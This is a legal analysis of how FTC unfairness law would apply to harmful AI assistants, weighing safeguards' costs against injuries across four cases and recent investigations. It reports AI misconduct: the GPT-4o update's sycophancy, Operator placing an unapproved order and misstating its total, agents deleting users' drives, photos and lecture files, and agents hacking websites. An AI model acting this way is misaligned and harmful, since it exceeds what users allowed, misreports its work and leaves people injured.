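The FTC's commissioners argued about how to weigh benefits against injury in the 2014 Apple case. After a parent entered a password, Apple let a child buy more items for fifteen minutes without it, and did not tell parents. Three commissioners, including Ohlhausen, voted for the settlement. They accepted that the fifteen-minute window was convenient and objected only to Apple's failure to disclose it, so they weighed the injury against the small cost of a notice.

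Joshua Wright cast the only vote against the settlement with Apple. In a speech, he said the agency had not adequately weighed the costs and benefits of Apple's business decisions. In his dissent, he compared tens of thousands of complaints with about 50 billion app downloads, and a hypothetical injury of $325 million, ten times the refunds in the settlement, with Apple's tens of billions of dollars in sales. Ohlhausen thought this was like weighing the burns from International Harvester's tractors against the value of the tractors. Wright later replied that he meant some of his figures only "to provide perspective".

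Wright and Ohlhausen also disagreed about how much a notice would burden customers. Wright calculated that more disclosure would be worthwhile only if it cost unaffected customers less than a penny per transaction, or about 1.5 seconds of their time. Ohlhausen replied that the settlement required one notice per device, not one per purchase. If a customer spent 30 seconds reading it and then made 20 transactions, the notice would take an average of 1.5 seconds per transaction. The average American was downloading almost nine apps a month, so most people would soon make more than 20 transactions.

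#### The argument for counting the whole product

A company could find some support in the wording of Section 5(n) for counting benefits that the challenged practice did not produce. In 1980, the FTC referred to benefits "that the practice produces". Congress copied most of the sentence in 1994 but left those words out, so the statute mentions benefits to consumers without specifying where they must come from. The company could argue that a court should not restore a limit that Congress removed.

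*Neovi* also helps the company a little, because the court discussed how useful the whole website was, even though the unfair practice was creating and delivering unverified checks. The court did not have to choose between counting the benefits of that practice and those of the whole website, because Qchex had no good evidence of either.

Wright's most persuasive point was that a change protecting some customers may "reduce the value of the platform for some other users" (quoted in The Hill's *FTC Republican*). AI assistants are especially prone to this problem because one model does many jobs. If a developer retrains a model to disagree with users more often, the model may also become more argumentative when someone wants help with a wedding speech.

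#### The argument for counting only the practice

Ohlhausen relies on the statute's references to an "act or practice". The injury has to come from the practice, so it makes sense to compare it with benefits that also come from the practice. The word "countervailing" also suggests a benefit that offsets the injury, and a practice does not offset an injury with a benefit users would have had anyway. Congress therefore probably did not need the words it left out in 1994, especially as it was largely writing the Commission's existing test into law.

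*International Harvester* is the best precedent for leaving a product's overall benefits out of the weighing. Farmers obviously benefited from the company's 1.3 million tractors, but the Commission did not weigh those benefits when it decided whether the company's failure to warn them of a hazard was unfair. It considered how rare the accidents were only when it ruled on deception.

Counting the whole product would also favor large companies. Ohlhausen warns that a company with enough valuable products could inflict considerable harm "with impunity", while a small company would be liable for the same conduct. Suppose two companies leave out the same safeguard and each causes $2 million in injuries. If one company's assistant is worth $1 million to its users and the other's is worth $1 billion, only the first would be liable.

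The practice-level reading is the better one, and it can account for Wright's practical point. If a safeguard makes the assistant worse at writing speeches, avoiding that loss is a benefit of leaving the safeguard out. The Commission should count that benefit, along with any users who would leave for a less careful competitor because of the safeguard. It should not count speeches that the assistant would write equally well with the safeguard.

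The two readings lead to the same result when nobody knows how to make the product safer. If the only way to stop an assistant from sometimes endorsing a delusion were to withdraw it, users would lose all its benefits, and the Commission would have to weigh all those benefits against the injury.

### Comparing less harmful alternatives

The Commission can isolate a practice's benefits only by comparing the practice with something else the company could have done. Selbst and Barocas find a demanding version of this comparison in the FTC's discrimination cases. According to The Regulatory Review, they say the agency has required a practice's harms to be "strictly necessary to achieve the benefits".

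Gillis and colleagues studied this comparison experimentally in lending. They trained between 250 and 464 models on each of three datasets, which covered incomes, credit risk and mortgage applications. They measured each model's accuracy and how much its approval rates differed between groups, such as men and women. They then asked when the law would require a lender to replace its existing model with a less discriminatory one.

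Under disparate impact, a doctrine of civil rights law, a lender may have to adopt a less discriminatory model if it serves the business about equally well. The researchers represented this by allowing a loss of up to two percentage points of accuracy. For unfairness, they allowed a larger loss if it reduced the disparity enough. The two rules often led to different models. In the credit data, some models nearly eliminated the disparity but lost 4.5 points of accuracy, which was acceptable only under the unfairness rule. In the income data, a model that lost less than one point of accuracy was acceptable only under disparate impact, because it reduced the disparity by just 0.75 points.

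Section 5(n) sets no fixed limit on how much usefulness an AI assistant can lose to a safeguard. Under such a limit, a company could reject any safeguard that blocked more than, say, 2% of good answers. Under Section 5(n), the Commission could object if a company left out a safeguard that blocked 5% but prevented enough serious injuries. It could not object if the safeguard blocked almost no good answers but also prevented almost no injuries.

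The lending experiment is simpler than a real case. Gillis and colleagues counted accuracy as the only benefit, leaving out lower prices and wider access to loans. They also had to choose how many points of accuracy to give up for a one-point reduction in disparity, because no official guidance sets a rate. With AI assistants, the Commission would have to weigh the harm of a poisoning against the loss from making thousands of other answers slightly less helpful.

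A company could also object that Section 5(n) does not require it to choose the best possible design. Gillis and colleagues acknowledge that unfairness has no formal requirement to consider alternatives. Regulators can imagine an improvement to almost any product, but this does not prove that the existing product does net harm. The Commission can answer by pointing to alternatives the company actually had, such as an older version of the model, a filter it had already tested, or a safeguard its competitors used. Some lenders will accept a less accurate model if it still outperforms an earlier version of their system. By that standard, an AI company could hardly call a safeguard intolerable if the assistant would still be more useful with it than last year's version was.

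### What assistants are worth to their users

Researchers have measured the benefits of AI assistants in several ways, but mostly for whole products.

#### Consumer surplus

The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated in August 2025 that generative AI had given Americans about $97 billion in consumer surplus in 2024. Consumer surplus is the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. They offered people a choice between keeping their AI tools for a month and giving them up for a sum of money. The average user wanted $98 to give them up. Collis and Brynjolfsson multiplied this by about 82 million users and twelve months. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the annual value at $172 billion by early 2026.

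These figures would help a company only if a court counted the benefits of the whole product. Even then, they would overstate those benefits because they cover all generative AI tools together. A ChatGPT user who lost access could switch to Claude or Gemini, so one company's assistant is worth less than $98 a month to most people. The figures also depend on what users believe about the assistant. A person who has received a wrong diagnosis and not yet discovered the error may ask for as much money to give up the assistant as someone who received a correct one.

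#### What people use ChatGPT for

In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, researchers from OpenAI and Harvard studied about 1.1 million conversations. Automated classifiers sorted the messages so that no person had to read them. Nearly 80% of use was for practical guidance, finding information or writing. Health, fitness, beauty and self-care made up 5.7% of messages, and relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9%.

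This evidence helps the Commission identify whom a safeguard would burden. A safeguard that affected only answers about health would leave more than 90% of ordinary use unchanged. But the study measured how often people used ChatGPT for each purpose, and a rare use can be very valuable. It also excluded users who said they were under 18, so it provides little evidence of what teenagers would lose under a safeguard meant for them.

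The researchers also used each user's next message to judge whether the user was satisfied. By July 2025, satisfied users outnumbered dissatisfied ones by more than four to one. But satisfaction is a poor measure of benefit when the danger is sycophancy. OpenAI's tests before release suggested that users liked the flattering GPT-4o update that the company later withdrew.

#### The Therabot trial

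The best evidence that a chatbot can improve mental health comes from a randomized trial of Therabot that Dartmouth researchers published in 2025. They recruited 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder. About half could use Therabot for four weeks, and used it for about six hours on average. The rest went on a waiting list. Among those who used Therabot, symptoms of depression fell by an average of 51% and symptoms of anxiety by 31%, much more than in the waiting group.

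A maker of companion apps would cite this trial to show that people in distress can benefit from talking to a chatbot. A safeguard that ended every conversation about depression could take that benefit away.

But Therabot differed from an ordinary assistant because the researchers trained it on dialogues they wrote with mental health experts and monitored its conversations. Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate answers. The results show what a chatbot can do with these safeguards, so they do not help a company that left them out. People on a waiting list also know they are getting no treatment, so some of the improvement may have come from attention and hope.

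A company could measure the benefits of a practice more directly by giving a safeguard to randomly chosen users and comparing them with users who don't have it. It could count how many in each group finished their tasks, complained or canceled their subscriptions. The results would be better evidence of what users lose because of the safeguard than any estimate of what AI is worth to the country.

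### A safeguard for health questions

Suppose an assistant answers 10 million health questions a year, and 1 answer in 100,000 causes an injury costing $20,000. That makes 100 injuries a year, costing $2 million in total. The company could have added a safeguard that blocks answers that look dangerous. It would have prevented 60% of the injuries, or $1.2 million, and cost $300,000 a year to run. It would also have blocked some good answers, each worth $2 to the user.

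| Yearly effect of the safeguard | If it blocks 1% of answers | If it blocks 8% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Injury prevented | $1.2 million | $1.2 million |
| Running cost | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Value of lost answers | $200,000 | $1.6 million |
| Result of leaving it out | Net harm of $700,000 | Net benefit of $700,000 |

If the safeguard blocks 1% of answers, leaving it out does more harm than good, and the Commission can prove this part of its case. If the safeguard blocks 8%, it costs $1.9 million in total, and the company wins. The harm and the benefit of leaving it out are equal when it blocks 4.5%.

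If the company could count the benefits of the whole product, they would outweigh the injury in either case. Ten million answers at $2 each are worth $20 million, ten times the total injury. The company could then leave out even a safeguard that cost nothing and blocked no good answers.

The $2 figure would be hard to prove. If a user can find the blocked information elsewhere with 50 cents' worth of effort, the user loses only 50 cents. The safeguard that blocks 8% would then cost $700,000 instead of $1.9 million, and leaving it out would do net harm of $500,000. But some blocked answers might have told a person with chest pain to call an ambulance. The Commission would have to subtract any injuries that the safeguard caused from those it prevented.

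The result can also depend on the company's size. A startup that answers one million health questions would prevent only $120,000 in injuries with the safeguard that blocks 1%. If the safeguard still cost $300,000 to run, the startup could lawfully leave it out. This protects competition, which Section 5(n) expressly allows the Commission to consider, but leaves the startup's users less protected. The startup could not justify leaving the safeguard out if it could rent a similar one from a larger company for a few thousand dollars.

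### Grave harm to a few people

The calculation is more troubling when the injury is a death. Section 5(n) does not exempt deaths from being weighed against benefits. In *International Harvester*, the Commission weighed one death and eleven burn injuries against the $2.8 million cost of a warning campaign. It did not assign a dollar value to the harm, but the cost works out to about $233,000 per victim, and few people would think that too much to spend on preventing such injuries.

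Other federal agencies do put a dollar value on preventing a death. The Department of Transportation uses a figure of more than $13 million when it evaluates safety rules. The figure is based on what people pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $130 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $13 million to prevent one expected death.

Using such a figure means that small gains to many users can outweigh a death, which is an uncomfortable result. Suppose a feature that makes an assistant more engaging is worth 20 cents a year to each of 100 million users and contributes to one suicide. The users' gains add up to $20 million, so the feature would pass the test.

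The philosopher T. M. Scanlon described a similar case in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). A technician at a television station is trapped under equipment and receiving painful electric shocks. The station can free him only by interrupting a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon argues that it should do so however many people are watching, because no viewer's complaint is nearly as serious as the technician's.

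The usual reply is that everyone accepts small risks of death for convenience. Governments could save lives by lowering every speed limit to 20 miles an hour, but most drivers would object, including some who will later die in crashes. Each driver shares in both the risk and the benefit of faster travel. This reasoning works for an assistant's rare and unpredictable errors, since almost any user could be harmed. It works less well when the company knows that the danger falls mainly on people who are already suicidal, because other users get most of the benefit.

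The Commission can often avoid this choice by challenging a narrower practice. A company that can recognize users in crisis can turn off the engaging feature just for people who show explicit signs of suicidal planning, a group that OpenAI estimated at 0.15% of users in a given week. Of 100 million users, that would be 150,000 people, who would lose a total of $30,000 at 20 cents each. Even if the system flagged ten times as many people, the loss would be $300,000, far less than the $13 million that the Department of Transportation would spend to prevent one death.

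## The full test applied to four cases

Many complaints about AI assistants would fail before a court had to weigh any benefits. In the four cases below, three real and one invented, how far a complaint gets depends on the facts. Each result is a prediction.

### Case 1: bromide instead of table salt

A 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history went to an emergency department and said his neighbor was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and tried to escape, and the hospital held him involuntarily. His doctors concluded that he had poisoned himself with bromide, a common ingredient of sedatives until American regulators phased it out between 1975 and 1989. His blood bromide level was more than 200 times the normal maximum. He spent three weeks in the hospital and recovered.

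*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a man who decided to remove chloride from his diet after reading about the harm done by table salt (sodium chloride). After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and ate it in place of salt for three months.

The doctors never saw the man's conversation with ChatGPT. He told them he had read there that bromide could replace chloride, and they thought the answer was probably about other uses, such as cleaning. They inferred from the dates that he had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0. They could not tell whether he had mentioned food or whether ChatGPT's replies included a warning.

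The doctors also asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, and its answer included bromide. The answer came with a caveat that context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. This makes the man's account more believable. But the doctors' question, as they describe it, did not mention food, so their test does not show what ChatGPT would have told someone who planned to eat the substitute.

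The Commission could charge OpenAI with releasing a model that named poisonous substitutes without a warning or a question about their purpose. One patient and one test would not establish that practice, so the Commission would need company records of similar answers. The hospital stay would easily establish substantial injury, but OpenAI would dispute the cause because the man had planned his experiment before he asked ChatGPT about it.

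OpenAI could also argue that he had three months to ask a doctor or look up the chemical he was eating. He had studied nutrition in college, so he knew more than most people about how to check. When Live Science asked about the case for its article *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*, OpenAI pointed to its terms, which state that its services are not meant for diagnosing or treating any health condition. That wording is less helpful than it looks, because a healthy man who changes his diet may not think he is treating anything.

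The Commission would reply that no one could learn from a general notice that a particular salt substitute is toxic. Few people today have heard of bromide poisoning. The poison also made it harder for the man to limit the damage, because bromide builds up in the body and can cause confusion and delusions. The first symptoms he noticed included acne, tiredness and poor sleep, which have many ordinary causes.

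The benefits would favor the Commission. Asking "What do you want to use it for?" would cost a chemistry student a few seconds.

On the known facts, the Commission would probably lose on avoidability. Most people would expect some risk in eating an unfamiliar chemical every day, and a quick search would have revealed it. The result could be different if the conversation log showed that the man had asked for something to put on his food and ChatGPT had recommended sodium bromide without a warning, because he would then have had much less reason to suspect danger. If he had asked only a chemistry question, the answer may have been correct.

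A Florida pastor's lawsuit shows how much a chat log can add to the evidence. Tech Justice Law's complaint in *Scott Winters v. OpenAI, Inc* quotes many of his messages with ChatGPT. When he asked about a numb thigh in October 2024, ChatGPT told him to consult a healthcare provider. His lawyers allege that such disclaimers became rarer as the conversations grew longer, and that ChatGPT began to give him treatment plans without them. In July 2025, it allegedly told him that tenderness in his groin was "not something dangerous", hours before blood clots in his lungs nearly killed him.

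OpenAI may contest these allegations, but both sides can check them against the full log. If the warnings did fade as the user came to rely more on the assistant, OpenAI could hardly use the early ones to show that he could have avoided the injury.

### Case 2: the GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and made it markedly more sycophantic. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admits that the new version went beyond flattery to "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

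OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday the 27th the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI traced the sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes the changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy. Three kinds of checks before the launch failed to stop the problem.

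| Check | What it showed | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Generally good results | They were not broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version | It did not measure sycophancy in enough detail |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some testers felt the behavior was "slightly off" | Nobody explicitly identified sycophancy |

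OpenAI decided that the users' approval outweighed the testers' unease, and it now says this was "the wrong call". Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, thought the company's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and user trials over its experts.

The Commission's most promising charge would be inadequate testing. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while" and had research under way on emotional reliance, but its launch process included no test for either. The Innovation Attorney's *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation* suggests a harsher theory, that a company may act unfairly if it releases a model knowing that it has put approval ahead of accuracy. OpenAI's own account does not show that it knew that much. The company knew of a general risk and heard a vague warning, but it had no test result comparable to the known dosing errors in the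 earlier example.

The charge would probably fail for lack of a substantial injury. OpenAI conceded that sycophantic conversations can "cause distress", but distress alone does not ordinarily count as substantial injury, and OpenAI's account does not identify anyone the update made ill. The Winters case does not show such an injury from the update either, because his medical emergency came more than two months after OpenAI withdrew it.

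The Commission could try to prove a significant risk from the number of people exposed. OpenAI estimated later that year that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If the same share applied to 500 million users at the time of the update, it could have reached 350,000 such people. If it put one in 10,000 of them in the hospital, it injured 35 people. But the one-in-10,000 rate is invented, and a court that followed the first *Kochava* ruling would want evidence for it.

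OpenAI may have that evidence in the records of its user trial, although a small trial would probably include too few crises to compare. The full release allows a larger comparison of the days before, during and after the update, but news events or changes in who used ChatGPT that week could still explain a small difference.

The Commission would have a stronger case on avoidability. OpenAI considered the update minor and did not announce it, so users had no reason to become more skeptical when it came out. The company could answer that the flattery was obvious enough that many people complained within days, and that anyone could have used ChatGPT's custom instructions to ask for blunter answers. But people who found the flattery absurd were in less danger than those who believed it and so had less reason to complain or change their settings.

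On benefits, OpenAI would have a serious argument that stopping a release whenever a tester had doubts would slow improvements. With several testers examining every release, at least one will often feel that something is off. The Commission would reply that users already had a working version and would have lost little by waiting for a sycophancy test. OpenAI has since promised to block launches over qualitative concerns even when quantitative results are good. Federal courts generally do not accept a later precaution as proof of earlier fault, but they can accept it as proof that the precaution was feasible.

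Even if the Commission could prove a violation, a court might refuse it an injunction, as happened in the Amazon case. OpenAI withdrew its update within days and changed its tests, so a judge might see little danger of a repeat. Records showing a clear rise in hospital admissions or self-harm among people who had the new version would give the Commission the evidence of injury it lacks. Its case would also be stronger if OpenAI had recognized the problem and left the update in place for months.

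### Case 3: an agent that buys or deletes without permission

In February 2025 the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked OpenAI's Operator, an AI agent that carried out tasks in its own web browser, to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. In a column that the NZ Herald reprinted, Fowler wrote that he had logged Operator in to grocery delivery services, where his credit cards were saved, and then walked away from the computer.

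A few minutes later, Fowler's phone alerted him to a purchase. Operator had ordered eggs for $13.19 from Instacart and added a tip, a priority fee and other charges, for a total of $31.43. It told him the total was $19.68. It had earlier found eggs for $5.99 on another site, which required a minimum order of $20.

#### The comparison with unauthorized billing

The FTC has long treated unauthorized charges as unfair. When it settled with Apple over children's in-app purchases, the FTC majority wrote that "companies may not charge consumers for purchases that are unauthorized", whether in a shop, on a website or on a phone. In the Amazon case, the judge's evidence of substantial injury included thousands of complaints and millions of dollars billed to customers who had no way to consent, Carrier Management (2016) reports.

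Fowler's $31 injury is small, so the Commission would have to show that many people suffered similar injuries. OpenAI told Fowler that it was examining why Operator "occasionally" failed to ask for confirmation, which suggests there were other cases. The company's logs should show how often this happened and how many users then complained or canceled an order.

OpenAI could argue that the billing cases differ because Apple and Amazon charged their customers themselves, whereas Instacart charged Fowler. *Neovi* weakens most of this argument, because Qchex did not take money from its victims' accounts itself either, but created and delivered the checks used to withdraw it. OpenAI could add that Fowler had given Operator access to his cards. The Commission would reply that he had asked it only to search, and that giving access to a card is not consent to every purchase.

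OpenAI's own safeguard is the Commission's best evidence that users could not reasonably have avoided the harm. According to Futurism, OpenAI's launch announcement said that Operator should ask for approval before "submitting an order". A user who expects to be asked has no reason to watch the screen. OpenAI would answer that Operator was a preview for subscribers who paid $200 a month and knew they were trying something experimental. But those subscribers had no particular reason to think that this safeguard would fail, and OpenAI admitted to Fowler that Operator had fallen short of it.

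Users may also be unable to recover the money. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* quotes a security executive who says once a customer has authorized an agent, banks treat its purchases as the customer's responsibility. In November 2026, only American Express offered cardholders protection against mistaken purchases by AI. According to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), a bank may be able to see what an agent spent but not what the shopper had approved.

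Better records solve only part of this problem. Google has developed a payment protocol that records what information each party to a purchase received. But according to Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), the protocol does not help when an agent buys something the user did not approve.

Kiplinger advises users to give an agent read-only access, or a separate bank account with a limited balance. A company could cite such advice to show that careful users can protect themselves. That argument is stronger in late 2026 than it was in early 2025, when Operator was among the first products of its kind. But few users would think to open a bank account before asking an assistant to compare egg prices.

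#### The benefits of not asking

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents could save people a great deal of time, challenge unfair charges for them and make it easier to switch between services. Most of these benefits come from having an agent at all, and users would keep nearly all of them if the agent asked before it spent money.

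A company that removed confirmations on purpose could claim a narrower benefit, which is fewer interruptions. Fowler himself complained that constant pauses for information were one of Operator's biggest limitations. Commissioner Wright defended Apple's billing design on similar grounds.

The benefit of not asking is small if the agent would ask only about purchases. Suppose that answering takes five seconds, worth 2.5 cents to the user, and that a mistaken order costs $31. Asking is worthwhile if it prevents more than one mistaken order per 1,240 purchases. For a $900 plane ticket, it is worthwhile if it prevents more than one per 36,000.

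OpenAI could not claim even this benefit for Operator, because it had intended Operator to ask for confirmation. According to AARP, when OpenAI later added agent features to ChatGPT, it told users that ChatGPT would ask permission before a purchase and refuse high-risk tasks such as bank transfers. Those safeguards make it hard to argue that confirmations are impractical.

If the logs showed thousands of unapproved purchases, the Commission would probably win. The result would change if users had knowingly turned confirmations off after a clear explanation of what the agent could then do, because they could have avoided the injury by leaving confirmations on.

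#### Deleted files

Some of the agents that have deleted users' files had much broader permissions than Operator. The incidents in the table come from The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025), NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack*, and Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. All three reports are based mainly on the users' own accounts.

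| Agent | What the user asked for or allowed | What the agent deleted | What the user got back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Antigravity, 2025 | Build a photo-sorting program, running commands without asking | Everything on one drive | Most files, from an existing backup |
| Claude Cowork, February 2026 | Organize a desktop and delete temporary Office files | About 15 years of family photos | The photos, with help from Apple |
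| Claude, reported in November 2026 | Renumber pages | A year of lecture notes and a syllabus | The files, through Dropbox |

Losing files can be a substantial injury even if the files have no market price. Mondaq's *Amazon Found Liable for Billing Parents for Children's Unauthorized In-App Charges* reports that the court in the Amazon case noted that harm did not have to be "monetary" to count. A user who recovers the files has still been injured if recovery took enough time and trouble, but the Commission would have a stronger case if a user had lost photos permanently.

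Users can avoid losing files more easily than they can avoid unapproved purchases, because they can make backups. People have long known that disks fail, and a backup protects against an agent's mistakes as well as a broken disk. The company would have a good defense if its users could easily have made a backup. That defense is weaker if the agent could also reach the backup, or if the task seemed too harmless to need one, such as changing the page numbers in a syllabus.

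Google could also point out that the Antigravity user, a Greek photographer, had chosen "Turbo mode", which let the agent run commands without his approval. He accepted part of the blame but faulted Google for providing no guardrail against obviously dangerous commands. He was not a professional programmer, and Google had advertised Antigravity to hobbyists as well as developers. The case would therefore depend on how well the setting's description warned a hobbyist of the danger. A description such as "Commands run automatically" would be a poor warning that the agent could erase an entire drive.

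### Case 4: dependence on a companion app without other loss

A 50-year-old woman who lives alone talks to a character in a free companion app for four hours every night. Over a year she stops seeing her friends. She becomes anxious when the app is offline, and she has twice deleted it and reinstalled it the next day. She still goes to work, her health has not changed and she has spent nothing. When she says goodnight, the character often pleads with her to stay, because its developer found that this kept people in the app longer.

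The Commission could identify a specific practice here, the decision to make the character plead with users who try to leave. It would have more trouble identifying a substantial injury, because loneliness and anxiety are subjective harms and the woman has no tangible injury to go with them.

Her lost time may be the best substitute. The courts in *Neovi* and the Amazon case counted the time victims spent getting their money back. If the pleading keeps the woman in the app for an extra twenty minutes a night, she loses about 120 hours a year, and 100,000 users like her would lose 12 million hours. She had already said goodnight, so the Commission could argue that she did not want to spend those minutes in the app.

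The developer would answer that the earlier victims spent their time repairing a loss, while this woman spent hers in a conversation she could have ended. Television serials end episodes in suspense to keep people watching, and games offer rewards for one more round. If extra time spent on an engaging product were an injury, the Commission could regulate most entertainment. A court would probably accept this objection, because the substantial injury requirement exists largely to keep the Commission from supervising people's tastes.

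The Commission could also cite OpenAI, which listed "emotional over-reliance" among the safety concerns that its sycophantic update raised. This would help show that developers can foresee dependence, but not that dependence without further loss is an injury the statute covers.

The other two elements would be closer. The woman can delete the app, but her two attempts suggest that doing so has become difficult, and nobody warned her about the pleading when she started using it. Companionship is a real benefit, but she would keep it if the character simply said goodnight. Some users may enjoy being missed, so the developer could offer the pleading as an option.

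The case would probably still fail for lack of substantial injury. The result could change if she lost her job because she stayed up talking, or developed an illness that her doctors attributed to the dependence. Winters's lawyers allege a similar connection, saying he became so attached to ChatGPT that he followed its advice over that of relatives who urged him to get medical care. The blood clots in his lungs would count as a substantial injury, and the attachment would help explain why he did not avoid it.

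### The four results

Countervailing benefits do not decide any of the four cases, because each involves a safeguard that would have cost users little.

| Case | Likely result | Deciding element | Fact that would change the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bromide poisoning | Commission loses | Reasonable avoidability | A log showing that he asked about food and got no warning |
| GPT-4o update | Commission loses | Substantial injury | Records linking the update to illness or self-harm |
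| Unapproved purchases | Commission wins, if there were many | Reasonable avoidability | Users had knowingly turned confirmations off |
| Dependence on a companion app | Commission loses | Substantial injury | A lost job or a diagnosed illness that the dependence caused |

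## Lawsuits, investigations and the legal limits on them

No court has yet decided under Section 5 whether an AI company treated its own users unfairly by releasing a harmful assistant. The Commission's record on AI consists mostly of settlements, and more of them concern false advertising than injuries. In 2026 the states moved faster than the Commission, under consumer protection laws that do not all use the three-part test.

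### Unfairness: Rite Aid and NGL Labs

The closest federal precedent for a charge of careless AI deployment is the Commission's case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which settled in December 2023. From 2012 to 2020, Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to spot people it suspected of shoplifting. When the system reported a match, employees might follow the customer, search them, order them to leave or call the police. The Commission alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches. Employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match. Over five days, the system matched a single stored photo to customers more than 900 times in more than 130 stores.

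The Commission objected to how Rite Aid used facial recognition, not to the technology itself. It alleged that Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy, had loaded it with poor-quality photos, had barely trained its staff and had not tracked false matches. Customers could not protect themselves because Rite Aid did not tell them about the system and discouraged employees from mentioning it. The settlement banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years and required it to delete the photos and any models built from them.

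The Rite Aid case helps the Commission argue that a company can act unfairly by deploying AI without testing it adequately. It helps much less in showing that consumers could not reasonably avoid the harm. Rite Aid's customers did not know the company was using AI to assess them, but someone who asks ChatGPT about a medicine has chosen to consult it and has seen a notice that it can make mistakes.

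NGL Labs ran an app that let people send anonymous messages to users who posted a link on social media. In July 2024 it settled with the Commission and the Los Angeles District Attorney for $5 million and agreed not to offer anonymous messaging apps to anyone under 18. The complaint alleged that NGL violated Section 5's ban on unfair practices by marketing the app to children and teenagers when it knew the app exposed them to bullying. It also alleged deception under Section 5, including a claim that AI filtered out bullying and fake messages that tempted users to pay up to $9.99 a week to learn who had sent them.

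Ferguson, not yet chairman, voted for the settlement but wrote separately that Section 5 does not forbid every anonymous messaging app for teenagers. His vote suggests that he would accept an unfairness charge if a company knew its product was hurting young people and marketed it to them anyway. That description would fit a companion app that advertised to teenagers after its own tests showed that it encouraged self-harm, but not Rytr, whose settlement he later set aside.

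### Deception cases need less proof

The Commission's case against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, shows why it often prefers to allege deception rather than unfairness. Workado advertised the tool as 98% accurate, but the Commission alleged in 2025 that independent tests had found it 53% accurate on general text. The Commission did not have to show that a teacher had wrongly failed a student, or consider whether customers could have tested the tool themselves.

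A similar case against an AI assistant would need a claim as specific as "98% accurate," which is easy to test. A slogan about an expert in the user's pocket may only be puffery.

### Snap and the companion chatbot inquiry

In January 2025, days before the change of administration, the Commission referred a complaint against Snap to the Justice Department. The Commission said its investigation had found that My AI, the chatbot in Snap's messaging app, posed risks to young users. It does not usually announce referrals, and it did not publish the complaint.

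Ferguson dissented, writing that the complaint misapplied Section 5 and conflicted with the First Amendment. He promised a fuller explanation if the Justice Department filed it. The department did not sue in the following months, so neither the charges nor his full argument became public. Snap said the Commission had identified no tangible harm, which would also be the natural defense under the substantial injury requirement.

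As chairman, Ferguson took a more cautious approach. In September 2025 the Commission ordered seven companies (Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI) to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions. It used Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it study an industry without accusing anyone. It asked how the companies test for harm to children before and after release, how they make money from engagement, and how they enforce age limits.

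The seven companies' answers to the study could matter more than a single settlement. They could show what a company measured and when, which the Commission needs to know to charge it with failing to act on known harm. They could also show that a competitor used a particular safeguard, which is the evidence the Commission needs to show that the safeguard was affordable.

### The 2026 investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic

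On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over dangers to consumers. In the preceding months, AI companies had disclosed that their agents had exceeded instructions and hacked outside websites, according to Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). Two weeks after confirming the investigation, the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, as CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports.

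The FTC's demands are each 50 pages long and cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. On 26 October the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and a spokesperson said people at other AI companies had received such demands. Anthropic warned investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to its models.

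The demands could lead to a claim of deception or of unfairness. Marketing materials are the usual evidence of deception, while records of incidents and safeguards would help to show what a company knew about a danger. But a subpoena does not accuse a company of breaking the law, and the incidents that attracted attention are hard to bring under the unfairness test. When an agent hacks a website, the victim is the website's owner, who may be a large business. The Commission would have to show injury to consumers, such as people whose data the agent exposed. *Neovi* would help the Commission make that argument, because the victims in that case had never used the defendant's product.

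### What Florida pleads against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026 in a state court in Highlands County. The complaint has ten counts. The first alleges unfair practices and the third alleges deceptive practices, both under the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. Others allege negligence, defective design and public nuisance.

The unfairness count lists ten practices, including failing to warn of ChatGPT's dangers, offering it to children without checking their ages, building features that promote compulsive use, and releasing it without adequate safety tests. Three of the ten depend on false statements about safety, reliability or ChatGPT's supposedly human character, so they overlap with the deception count.

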